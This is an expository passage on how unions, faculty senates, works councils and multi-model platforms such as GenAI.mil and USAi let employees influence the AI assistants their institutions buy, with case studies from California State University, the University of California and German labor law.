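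An agency could bring users' complaints into the contract by including them in its tests. It might ask employees for 400 examples of work the assistant should handle, remove confidential details, and run the examples whenever the supplier changes the model. The tests could measure flattery or needless refusals if those mattered to employees, even though M-26-04's reporting channels might not cover them. The agency would still choose the examples and decide which failures to raise with the supplier. An employee who thought it had left out the most important problems would have to persuade the agency to act, because the supplier owes its duties to the government.

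## Unions, faculty senates and works councils

An employer can ignore one employee's complaint about its AI assistant, but it may have a legal duty to deal with an organization that represents thousands of them. A union negotiates contracts on pay and working conditions. A faculty senate is an elected body through which professors help run a university. A works council, common in continental Europe, is a committee that employees elect to deal with management, separately from any union.

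Their influence depends on what they can require of the employer.

| Power | What the employer must do | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell employees about the assistant | Introduce it whatever they think |
| Consultation | Hear their objections before deciding | Decide against them |
| Bargaining over effects | Negotiate over what the assistant does to workload, job security or discipline | Choose the assistant |
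| Co-determination | Reach an agreement or accept a neutral board's ruling | Go ahead on those terms |
| Strike | Nothing, though work may stop | Refuse and bear the cost |

Organized users could try to change the purchasing decision, the rules for using the assistant, or how it behaves. So far they have had the most success with the rules.

### The ChatGPT contract at California State University

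In February 2025, California State University (CSU) announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to all its students, faculty and staff. The 18-month contract cost about $17 million, and CSU did not invite competing bids. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes an internal planning document from December 2024 that described a partnership with OpenAI as a big branding opportunity. Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, said CSU chose OpenAI because it was the most cost-effective way to reach more than half a million people.

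Cal State provides ChatGPT Edu by default, and some people have refused to use it. Student representatives had little part in the decision. Katie Karroum, an officer of the statewide student association, was shocked to see the announcement, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*.

The California Faculty Association, a union of 29,000 professors, lecturers, librarians, counselors and coaches, responded in March 2025 by filing an unfair labor practice charge with the state's labor board. According to the union's *Our Work Regarding AI*, the charge argued that CSU had failed to negotiate over faculty rights and the effects of its AI program. The board scheduled a meeting for July 2026. By then the first contract had run out and CSU had signed another, so a ruling for the union would have come too late to affect the original purchase.

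### The petition and the renewal

In January 2026, faculty delivered a petition asking CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, to let the university's ChatGPT Edu contract expire and spend the savings on protecting jobs. San Francisco State University professors Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln wrote the petition, Action Network's *Cancel ChatGPT Edu Invest in Humans*, which objects partly to how the assistant behaves. It says that ChatGPT Edu does not answer from reliable peer-reviewed sources and is "indifferent to whether its answers are correct". The petition asked for cancellation, though CSU could have taken this complaint to OpenAI as a request for better sourcing.

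The petition also described ChatGPT Edu as identical to the free version apart from privacy and security, but Michigan Public reported that it has features the free version lacks. Two professors at Chico State, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, defended the contract, arguing that without it, students who couldn't afford a subscription would have only the limited free version and the university's data would be less secure.

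In spring 2026, CSU renewed its contract for three years at $13 million a year, or $39 million in total. The annual price rose about 15% during a budget crisis. It works out to about $24 a year for each of CSU's roughly 470,000 students and 63,000 employees.

Clark replied that the petition did not reflect overall sentiment at CSU, and that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewal. Clark also cited a fall 2025 survey with more than 94,000 responses, in which 64% of students said AI had helped their learning. But 65% of students and 59% of faculty doubted that AI was benefiting education overall. CSU had not asked whether respondents agreed with the contract, so the results don't show whether most of them wanted it renewed.

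In the survey, about 84% of students used ChatGPT, but only around a quarter of those, or roughly 21% of respondents, used ChatGPT Edu, the version CSU supplied. Most used the free version, although CSU offered them a better one at no charge. If the same share of all CSU students used ChatGPT Edu, it would have about 99,000 student users, and the new price would be about $130 a year for each of them, leaving out faculty and staff. Many students may not have known they had access, or may have wanted to keep their chats away from the university. CSU renewed even though most students were not using the product.

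When CSU renewed the contract, its chief financial officer, Patrick Lenz, told faculty and staff that the system would expand training and create clear, consistent guidance on AI use and privacy. Students had complained that some professors encouraged AI while others penalized any sign of it. The day after Lenz's announcement, a spokesperson had no further details of the planned guidance, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*.

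On October 20, 2026, students at San Diego State University, part of CSU, protested and called on the system to cancel its contract with OpenAI. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reported that their signs expressed a wide range of concerns about AI. If the students had protested in the spring, CSU could have met their demand by not signing. By October, it was less than four months into a three-year contract and would have had to end it early. Unlike faculty, the students had no union contract negotiations in which to press their demand.

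### What the faculty union wants in its contract

The union has more leverage in its own contract negotiations, where it wants a permanent article on AI. The two sides exchanged drafts in the summer of 2026. The table compares the California Faculty Association's *Article X Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with California State University's reply, *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

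| Subject | Union's draft, June 29 | CSU's draft, July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An article in the main contract | A separate memorandum with an expiry date |
| AI in courses | Faculty decide whether to use it | The same |
| Discipline for using or refusing AI | Banned, unless the job requires AI | Banned if it is the only reason, with the same exception |
| Replacing faculty | AI can't be the instructor of record or take over other faculty work | AI can't be the instructor of record |
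| Evaluating and monitoring faculty | No use of AI for either | No such ban, but AI may not decide employment actions on its own |
| New AI systems | Both sides negotiate if major developments require new terms | CSU may introduce, change or drop them, and negotiates only over their effects |

In its first offer, in March, California State University (CSU) described its terms as "general, aspirational principles" that were not meant to create new rights or obligations. It repeated this in its July draft, so faculty might find that draft's protections hard to enforce. By July, CSU and the union had agreed on almost all the wording about discipline, but CSU wanted to add the words "by itself". If a lecturer refused to use ChatGPT and also handed in a course plan late, CSU's wording would let a dean cite both in a disciplinary letter, while the union's would let the dean cite only the late plan.

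Both sides accept that the protection does not apply where AI use is a stated requirement of the position or assignment, and this exception could matter more. A department could write ChatGPT into the description of a new job, so that whoever took the job would be required to use it rather than just given access by default.

The last row of the table covers who controls the purchase. CSU accepts a duty to discuss how an AI system affects matters such as workload, but not whether to buy it. The union's draft wouldn't give the union a veto either. Even if CSU accepted the whole draft, ChatGPT Edu would remain in place and OpenAI would not have to change how it answers. The draft doesn't address errors, refusals, flattery or which model faculty get. Its main effect would be to make it safer for faculty to stop using the assistant.

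### The bill and the strike vote

The union also co-sponsored Senate Bill 928, by Senator Sabrina Cervantes, to prevent CSU from replacing faculty with AI. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill quotes Cervantes's complaint that CSU approved the OpenAI contract without faculty consent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, and it became law on August 27, 2026, according to Digital Democracy's *SB 928* (2026).

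The law requires every instructor of record, and anyone else CSU employs as faculty, to be a person who meets the trustees' rules for the job. It probably still lets CSU give individual tasks to AI. A campus could not appoint a chatbot as a counselor, but it might hire fewer counselors and direct students to a chatbot in the evenings. The union's contract demand would prevent this by barring CSU from assigning any faculty work to AI. In its *Side-by-Side Breakdown of CFA Proposals vs Management Takebacks* (2026), the California Faculty Association complains that management refused this protection for counselors, librarians and coaches.

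*Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (Local News Matters, 2026) reports few examples of California State University trying to replace faculty with AI. Kevin Wehr, who leads the faculty union's bargaining team, wanted to act before the technology made replacing faculty easy. Other unions also got new state laws on AI that year. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed limits on how employers can use AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers.

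After more than a year of contract talks, the California Faculty Association announced on November 20 that 97% of members who voted had authorized a strike. The union's statement, reprinted in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *California Faculty Association (CFA) Members Vote YES to Authorize a Strike* (2026), lists "Artificial Intelligence protections" among its aims, along with pay, workload, academic freedom and more predictable work for lecturers. Farzan (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1* that the strike will start on February 1, 2027, unless the two sides agree on a contract.

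A strike threat puts far more pressure on CSU than a petition does, because a strike could stop classes on every campus. But members voted on all the demands together, so the 97% doesn't measure how many would strike over AI. Late in negotiations, the union might also give up the ban on AI monitoring for a larger raise, and many members would probably consider that a good trade.

### One hour's notice at the University of California

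The University of California (UC), a public system separate from CSU, made an agreement with OpenAI in 2024 that let individual campuses buy ChatGPT. On November 19, 2026, UC announced a one-year agreement to give all students and faculty access to ChatGPT Edu from December 1 for $1.2 million. This is less than a tenth of what CSU pays each year, although the two contracts may cover different services.

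Using the assistant is optional. Faculty decide whether to allow AI in their courses, and members of the university can still use other assistants. UCLA, one of the campuses, already gives students free access to Google's Gemini.

UC's professors have a formal role in governing the university through the Academic Senate, which controls courses and degree requirements but has a mostly advisory role on spending. Administrators can treat a systemwide ChatGPT contract as a software purchase, while professors may see it as a decision about teaching. The University of California Faculty Association, which is separate from the Senate, argued in October in *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) that AI should be "a matter of Senate authority".

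On October 30, Susannah Scott, chair of the Senate's Academic Council, wrote to UC's president, James Milliken, that the council did not oppose AI or giving researchers access to it. But LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Senate leaders thought the wider deal unwise. One faculty worry, according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026), was that the deal could look like an endorsement of AI in every course.

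Scott wrote again the day after the announcement, saying UC had gone ahead without properly consulting the Senate. The Senate had learned of the final decision one hour before the public did. According to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), Scott acknowledged in the letter that professors disagree about the deal itself but are "united in our concern about the decision-making process".

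*캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026) reports that the university maintains it did consult. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The council had written a letter about the proposal by October 30, so UC had at least heard its objections three weeks before the announcement. Scott complains that the objections made no visible difference and that UC didn't come back to the Senate before it decided.

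UC also defended the deal on its merits, saying that students had uneven access to AI and that a shared contract would give everyone the same tools whether or not they could pay. It argued that people across the university already used AI, so it was better for them to do so under terms UC had negotiated. Van Williams, the university's chief information officer, said that members would "have their data protected if they choose to use them".

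The Senate's letters did not stop the purchase or change the assistant. They may still influence the rules, because UC has promised to work with the Senate as campuses introduce ChatGPT, and Scott noted that "critical questions about campus deployments remain". The contract's short term also helps the Senate, because UC has to decide again by December 2027, while CSU has no such decision due until mid-2029.

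In February 2026 the University of Colorado agreed to pay OpenAI $2 million a year for three years, renewable annually, to give ChatGPT Edu to more than 100,000 people. Hundreds of faculty, staff and students signed a letter objecting to a lack of transparency and technical oversight, according to Colorado Public Radio's *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026). The university introduced the assistant anyway, but opponents can use what people learn each year to argue against renewal.

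### Co-determination in Germany

German works councils have a stronger right than the faculty at either California university. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a ruling risks a court order to stop.

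Since 2021 the law has also mentioned AI by name. Employers must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures and discuss the consequences with it. When a council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. These rights exist only where employees have elected a council. Public universities and ministries have staff councils instead, under separate laws.

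The Hamburg labor court considered how this applies to ChatGPT on January 16, 2024. A corporate group had unblocked ChatGPT and published guidelines for using it at work, including a rule that employees label what they made with AI. Employees used it in a browser, through private accounts that the employer did not pay for. The group's works council asked the court for an interim order to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines until the company had negotiated.

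The court refused, holding that the guidelines told people how to do their work. German works councils have a say over rules on workplace conduct but not over instructions about the work itself. The court also found that ChatGPT gave the employer no way to monitor anyone, because OpenAI held the data from the private accounts and the employer couldn't see it. The browser could record that somebody had visited the site, but the council had already signed an agreement on browsers. The council also argued that ChatGPT endangered employees' health, but it did not show a specific danger.

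The ruling's reasoning would help works councils against a mandate, even though the ruling looks like a defeat for them. An employer that supplies ChatGPT Enterprise or Copilot can usually monitor at least who uses it and how often. In 2022 the Federal Labor Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, had already treated the companywide introduction of Microsoft's office software as subject to co-determination because it allowed central monitoring. Copilot is part of the same software in many offices. German employees may therefore have more collective control over an assistant their employer requires than over one they choose themselves.

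A works council could use that control to keep managers from seeing individual query counts, which would make a quota like the Chinese medical-device company's very hard to enforce. It could also limit who may search the chat logs and for what purpose, so employees would have less to fear from attaching a conversation to a complaint. Accenture excluded staff in 12 European countries when it began to collect log-ins, and rules of this kind may have been one reason.

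The council's right over monitoring is much less useful against an assistant that gives bad answers. If Copilot misreads contracts but records nothing about the people who use it, the council cannot use the monitoring rule to block it. If the assistant does keep logs, the council can offer a quick agreement on them in return for better answers, and an employer in a hurry might accept. But if the talks fail, the conciliation board can rule only on monitoring.

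French works councils have a right to be consulted, which gives them the power to delay. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI applications until consultation with its works council ended. The company had started a pilot before the council had finished giving its opinion. It called the pilot an experiment, but the court found that employees were already using the tools, so the company had in effect begun to introduce them. The council could not veto the applications, but the delay gave the company a reason to answer the council's questions.

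### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

The European Union's AI Act will give workers throughout the EU a much weaker right, including many who have no works council. Before using a *high-risk* AI system in the workplace, an employer will have to tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment the EU agreed that year postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the systems most relevant to employment.

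These are systems that employers use to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behavior or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A general assistant that drafts emails and summarizes reports is not normally one of them. If a manager used the same assistant to rank job applicants or score employees' work, the duty could apply. Counting log-ins probably wouldn't trigger it, because that doesn't require AI.

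Under this rule, the employer has to inform people but doesn't need their opinion or consent. A notice that Copilot will help to assess performance would be enough, even if every employee objected. The Act leaves stronger national rights in place, so a German employer would still have to reach an agreement with its works council. Elsewhere, a union could at least learn from a notice what to bargain about.

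### Agreements that reach the assistant itself

Collective agreements that changed how an AI assistant answers are hard to find. The closest case is a dispute at Sacramento State, another CSU campus, over bots that administrators had made or planned.

The faculty union alleged that Alexander Sidorkin, then the campus's chief AI officer, had built an AI tool to interpret the union's contract, and that the tool gave people incorrect information. According to the union's complaint, CSU stopped using the tool after the union objected. If so, an organized group got a faulty assistant withdrawn, which a single user's thumbs-down rating is unlikely to achieve. But CSU did not correct the tool, and the errors may not have been why CSU withdrew it, since the union had also objected to the tool's existence.

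The same complaint covered Sidorkin's offer to build tutoring bots from professors' course materials and a proposed recommendation that students use AI for mental health support when no counselor was available. CSU denied that it had used any bots as counselors, and Sidorkin said the recommendation was simply to use ChatGPT. The two sides settled in March 2026. The union withdrew its complaint, and Sacramento State agreed to negotiate before introducing bots whose primary purpose is to do faculty work or evaluate faculty. The agreement is a gain for the union, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT Edu in general or bots that professors make for their own courses.

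Some members did not welcome the union's intervention. Sidorkin, who is also a union member, said the charges made the union look like Luddites. About 18 professors had sent him their materials on the first day, and dozens at Sacramento State have built chatbots for their courses. Patrick Oberle, a geography professor and another member, described trying to accommodate both colleagues who oppose AI's existence and colleagues who are excited about it. Those two groups can agree on a right to use or refuse AI far more easily than on how an assistant should behave.

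Several other American college unions have negotiated contract terms on AI, according to *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*, published by the NEA, the country's largest teachers' union. A union that wanted to influence the assistant itself could start with the institution's settings, which can be changed without OpenAI having to retrain a model. At CSU, it could ask for a say in which models faculty can use, or for a month in which professors test a new model on questions from their own fields before it becomes the default.

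Unions have understandably put jobs first, since losing a post harms a professor far more than losing a few minutes to a wrong answer. A union whose members fear replacement may also be reluctant to help the university obtain a more capable assistant.

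## Offering several models instead of one

An institution can give its members some influence over their AI without waiting for a union contract by approving several models and letting each person choose. This restores a limited form of exit, since a user who dislikes one model can switch to another while the institution keeps control of security and spending.

### How a multi-model platform works

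In the fullest version, an employee signs in once with a work account and picks a model from a menu. Administrators decide which models appear, add new ones after a review and can remove any of them for everyone at once. The same rules on access, record-keeping and confidential data apply to every model.

The platform stores everyone's chats, documents and saved instructions. When an employee sends a request, the platform passes the text and any relevant files to the chosen model, then saves the answer. The finance officer who got conflicting answers about a hotel could send the same conversation to a second model in seconds, without uploading the travel policy again. But if the policy on file is out of date, the second model will probably get the rule wrong too.

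Each supplier earns money only when people use its model. The buyer pays for the tokens and can set a monthly limit for each department.

### What the buyer and supplier learn

In the earlier example of a university with 10,000 users, a fall in quality would make 800 of them cancel if they were paying for themselves. Under a 36-month contract at $20 per person per month, the supplier lost nothing until renewal. If the university instead offered several models and paid by use, and each person used $20 worth of model A a month, A's supplier would lose $16,000 in the first month if the 800 moved to model B, as much as it would have lost from private subscribers.

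People can also switch models for just one kind of work. If the 800 use B only for long documents, and these make up a quarter of their use, A's supplier loses $4,000 a month. The university can look at which requests moved to B and send A's supplier examples of them, which are much more useful than a list of canceled accounts.

Spending is a crude measure of preference. If two models cost the same per token and people choose them equally often, a model that writes answers twice as long as the other's will account for two-thirds of the spending. The buyer should count people and conversations as well as dollars. Users who don't see the bill may pick the most expensive model for everything, while a department near its spending limit may push them toward the cheapest. Some users will prefer a model because it flatters them, so the buyer also needs to test whether the popular model gives correct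 answers.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, is the largest of the American examples. It launched on December 9, 2025, and for almost nine months offered only a military version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended a plan to add Claude too, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

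| Date | Reported users | Assistants on offer |
|---|---|---|
| About February 2026 | More than 1 million | Gemini |
| April 2026 | More than 1.2 million | Gemini |
| June 2026 | More than 1.6 million | Gemini |
| August 31, 2026 | 1.7 million | Gemini, with ChatGPT and Grok added that day |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

The first figure comes from DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, the April figure from DefenseScoop (2026), and the June figure from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The latest figure comes from Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

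Most of this growth came while Gemini was the only option, so it is weak evidence of demand for a choice of models. If 1.7 million people had ever used the platform by the end of August, the September figure implies that roughly 300,000 more tried it within about three weeks. They may have come for the new assistants, or because of training or pressure from commanders. The totals also don't show how many people chose each assistant.

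GenAI.mil has a single login, but its assistants apparently do not share everything users store in them. ChatGPT's military version keeps files and conversations in its own projects, while Grok has separate workspaces and "playbooks" for repeated tasks. Pentagon staff can now get a "first, second and third opinion", as Lopez put it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. But someone who has spent months building projects in one assistant may have to rebuild them to move to another.

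### USAi and the Office of Personnel Management

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, launched USAi in August 2025 as a free platform for federal agencies to experiment with models from several companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic. GSA removed Anthropic's models after President Trump's order in February 2026. Will (2026) reported on September 2 in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies would now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". GSA did not answer Will's questions about the details.

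USAi comes closest to the full design because it combines a shared platform with payment by use. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, said in an October webinar that GSA saves agencies months by handling the buying and testing. Palmer was also standardizing the platform's *telemetry*, the data it records about how people use it. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) doesn't report the number of users or break down usage by model, but standard telemetry could help agencies produce that breakdown.

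Staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) already had Microsoft Copilot when the agency added ChatGPT in September 2025, according to Government Executive's *OPM adds OpenAI to its employees’ computers* (2025). By September 2026 they could also use Grok and Claude. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wanted staff to be able to switch to the best tool as the technology changed, so that suppliers would "compete for our business every day".

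OPM has published more about its users than the other two, but not what Starr would need to judge that competition. More than 70% of staff use at least one of the models. Jamison reported that OPM's AI tools had a *net promoter score* of 17.9 in a June survey. This score is normally the percentage of people who give a product 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, minus the percentage who give it 6 or less. OPM's score covered all the tools together, so high ratings for one tool could have hidden low ratings for another.

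Opinion also varied widely within OPM. The director's office, which had announced ChatGPT to employees, gave the tools a score of +95.7, so almost everyone who answered there was enthusiastic. That score could come from as few as 23 people, 22 of whom gave a 9 or 10. The agency's average was 17.9, so many employees elsewhere must have been much less impressed.

### Which models people choose

Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) is the best published comparison of AI use across US agencies, though it counts projects rather than people. It examined the government's 2025 inventories, which leave out the Pentagon and most national security work. Of the more than 400 entries that named a supplier, 234 used technology based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft Copilot, while 33 used Google's, 26 used Claude and three used Grok.

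Price probably doesn't explain Grok's result, since it cost 42 cents per agency and its competitors were nearly free too. But Grok had joined the federal program only that September and did not yet have one of the main approvals for sensitive work. In the inventories, a pilot with five users also counts the same as a chatbot for a whole department, and managers presumably chose many of the tools.

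Reuters also interviewed a Pentagon source who said that many staff preferred other companies' tools to Grok. At the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, people used Gemini for engineering analysis and preferred Claude for coding, writing and research. This is one anonymous person's account, but it suggests that asking which single model employees like best could be a mistake.

There is little public evidence that employees' choices have led any of these agencies to add or drop a supplier. OPM removed Claude from its list of AI uses on March 4, 2026, days after Trump's order. It added Grok and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex in the same update, but told FedScoop that this work was already under way. The Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil three months after Reuters reported that many staff preferred Grok's competitors. By September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work off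 Anthropic's models because of the contract dispute, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

GSA may consider how much agencies use a product when it arranges new offers. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs its office of IT products, said at an event in August that GSA looks at both the government's needs and which products "may not have taken flight so much", Will reported. But Smeltzer was describing agencies' demand for products in general, and she gave no example of an AI model that GSA had dropped for lack of users.

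### The first model on the menu

Many people never change a default, so the model that appears first may get most of the use regardless of its quality. An OPM spokesperson told Reuters that Copilot was the most commonly used tool at the agency. Copilot was available there before ChatGPT, and OPM's compliance plan describes the agency's AI assistants as part of its office software. On GenAI.mil, Gemini had a head start of almost nine months.

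Suppose a platform opens with model A, and 70% of users never change the setting. Of the 30% who choose deliberately, 40% pick A and 60% pick B. A's share of users is

70% + (30% × 40%) = 82%,

although most of those who made a choice preferred B. The buyer can detect this by making B the default in a random half of its offices. A's share there would be 30% × 40% = 12%. The gap of 70 percentage points shows how many people keep whatever they are given, and dividing 12% by the remaining 30% recovers the 40% who prefer A. The test doesn't reveal what the other 70% would choose if they compared the two.

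Pricing can also favor the default. If Copilot is included in the agency's office license and ChatGPT is billed by use, every employee who switches to ChatGPT raises the agency's costs.

### The cost of another model

Adding a model takes time, even for a buyer with the Pentagon's resources. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported the original target for ChatGPT, which arrived about eight weeks late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing. At launch, the military's ChatGPT used GPT-5.4 Terra, while users waited for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. A platform can therefore offer several companies' models and still give its users older versions than the public has.

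Someone also has to maintain each model. Agency officials told the GAO, Congress's audit office, that they struggled to find enough technical resources and money for generative AI and to keep their rules on its use up to date.

In the earlier example of a university with 20,000 users, a security review, legal work and a new contract cost $200,000. Suppose 3,000 of those users would prefer a third model, and each values its answers at $5 a month more than those of the models already offered. The gain in the first year is 3,000 × $5 × 12 = $180,000, slightly less than the cost. If ten such universities shared one review, the third model would be well worth adding, which is the best argument for a shared platform like USAi. Since leading models make many of the same mistakes, a third one may also catch fewer errors than the buyer expects.

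### When the platform becomes the lock-in

An official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having three suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but leaving GenAI.mil itself would now be much harder than replacing Gemini. All but one of the military services made it their main AI platform within about two months. In its first six months, users deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents there, and in June 2026 the department moved GAMECHANGER, its older tool for searching policy documents, onto the platform.

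The Pentagon runs its own platform, but a university that rents one from a software company might be able to change models easily and still be unable to afford to change platforms. It therefore needs the right to export its chats and agents from the platform as well as from each model's supplier. USAi was free for a year and then became a paid service. Its users also depend on GSA's choice of models, since one GSA decision removed Anthropic's models from every agency's menu.

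### Choice without a right to refuse

On the day GenAI.mil launched, a pop-up on Pentagon computers read "I want YOU to use AI". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every member of the department was expected to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Since August, employees have been able to choose among three assistants, but this doesn't help someone who objects to using AI at all. Because Hegseth told everyone to use AI, it is also hard to tell how many of the two million weekly users wanted an assistant.

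### Cheaper measures

A small college may not be able to run a platform with several models, but it can still give users more influence over the one model it has.

| Measure | What institutions have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out with an equal alternative | The University of California (UC) makes its assistant optional and allows others | A guarantee that refusing costs nobody marks, pay or extra work |
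| Short contracts | UC's one-year deal, and a one-month extension of Claude's federal price | Tying each renewal to users' test results |
| User panel before renewal | California State University's advisory committee | A panel drawn by lot, including people who stopped using the assistant |
| Published complaint counts | Federal agencies must collect certain complaints | Publishing how many they receive and fix |

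An opt-out protects users only if the alternative is as good. A student who declines to use ChatGPT for an exercise should have another way to earn the same grade in about the same time. That is easy to arrange for an essay, but much harder in an office where staff can only get case files through the assistant. The institution can also track how many people opt out. If 3% of students decline in the fall and 9% in the spring, it should ask them why, because some will object to the model's answers and others to AI itself.

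Short contracts let the buyer decide again sooner, but they also create uncertainty. In September 2026 Will reported that Anthropic had extended its $1 federal offer by a month, to October 31. FedScoop reported the replacement terms on October 27, four days before the old ones ended. An agency could hardly ask staff to spend October building agents in Claude when it didn't know what Claude would cost in November.

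A user panel is cheap, but administrators who pick its members can get the answer they want. California State's committee unanimously backed its ChatGPT contract despite the faculty petition. Choosing members by lot would help, as would giving the panel several weeks to test a competitor. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services planned a related pilot to learn how employees use more advanced AI before deploying it widely, according to *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026). The pilot would inform the department but give participants no say in the purchase.

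Surveys could reach people a panel misses. The Federal News Network commentary *The federal employee survey should reveal what is really driving AI resistance* (2026) proposes finding out what federal employees are resisting before managers call them resistant to AI. An employee who distrusts the AI's answers needs a different response from one who fears losing their job.

Publishing complaint counts would let users see whether anyone acts on what they report. A university could list each month how many complaints it received, how many it sent to the supplier and how many led to a fix. But a manager who wants the total to look good could discourage people from complaining. The university could guard against this by having staff check a random sample of the AI system's answers every month. If errors in the sample rise while complaints fall, users have probably stopped reporting them.
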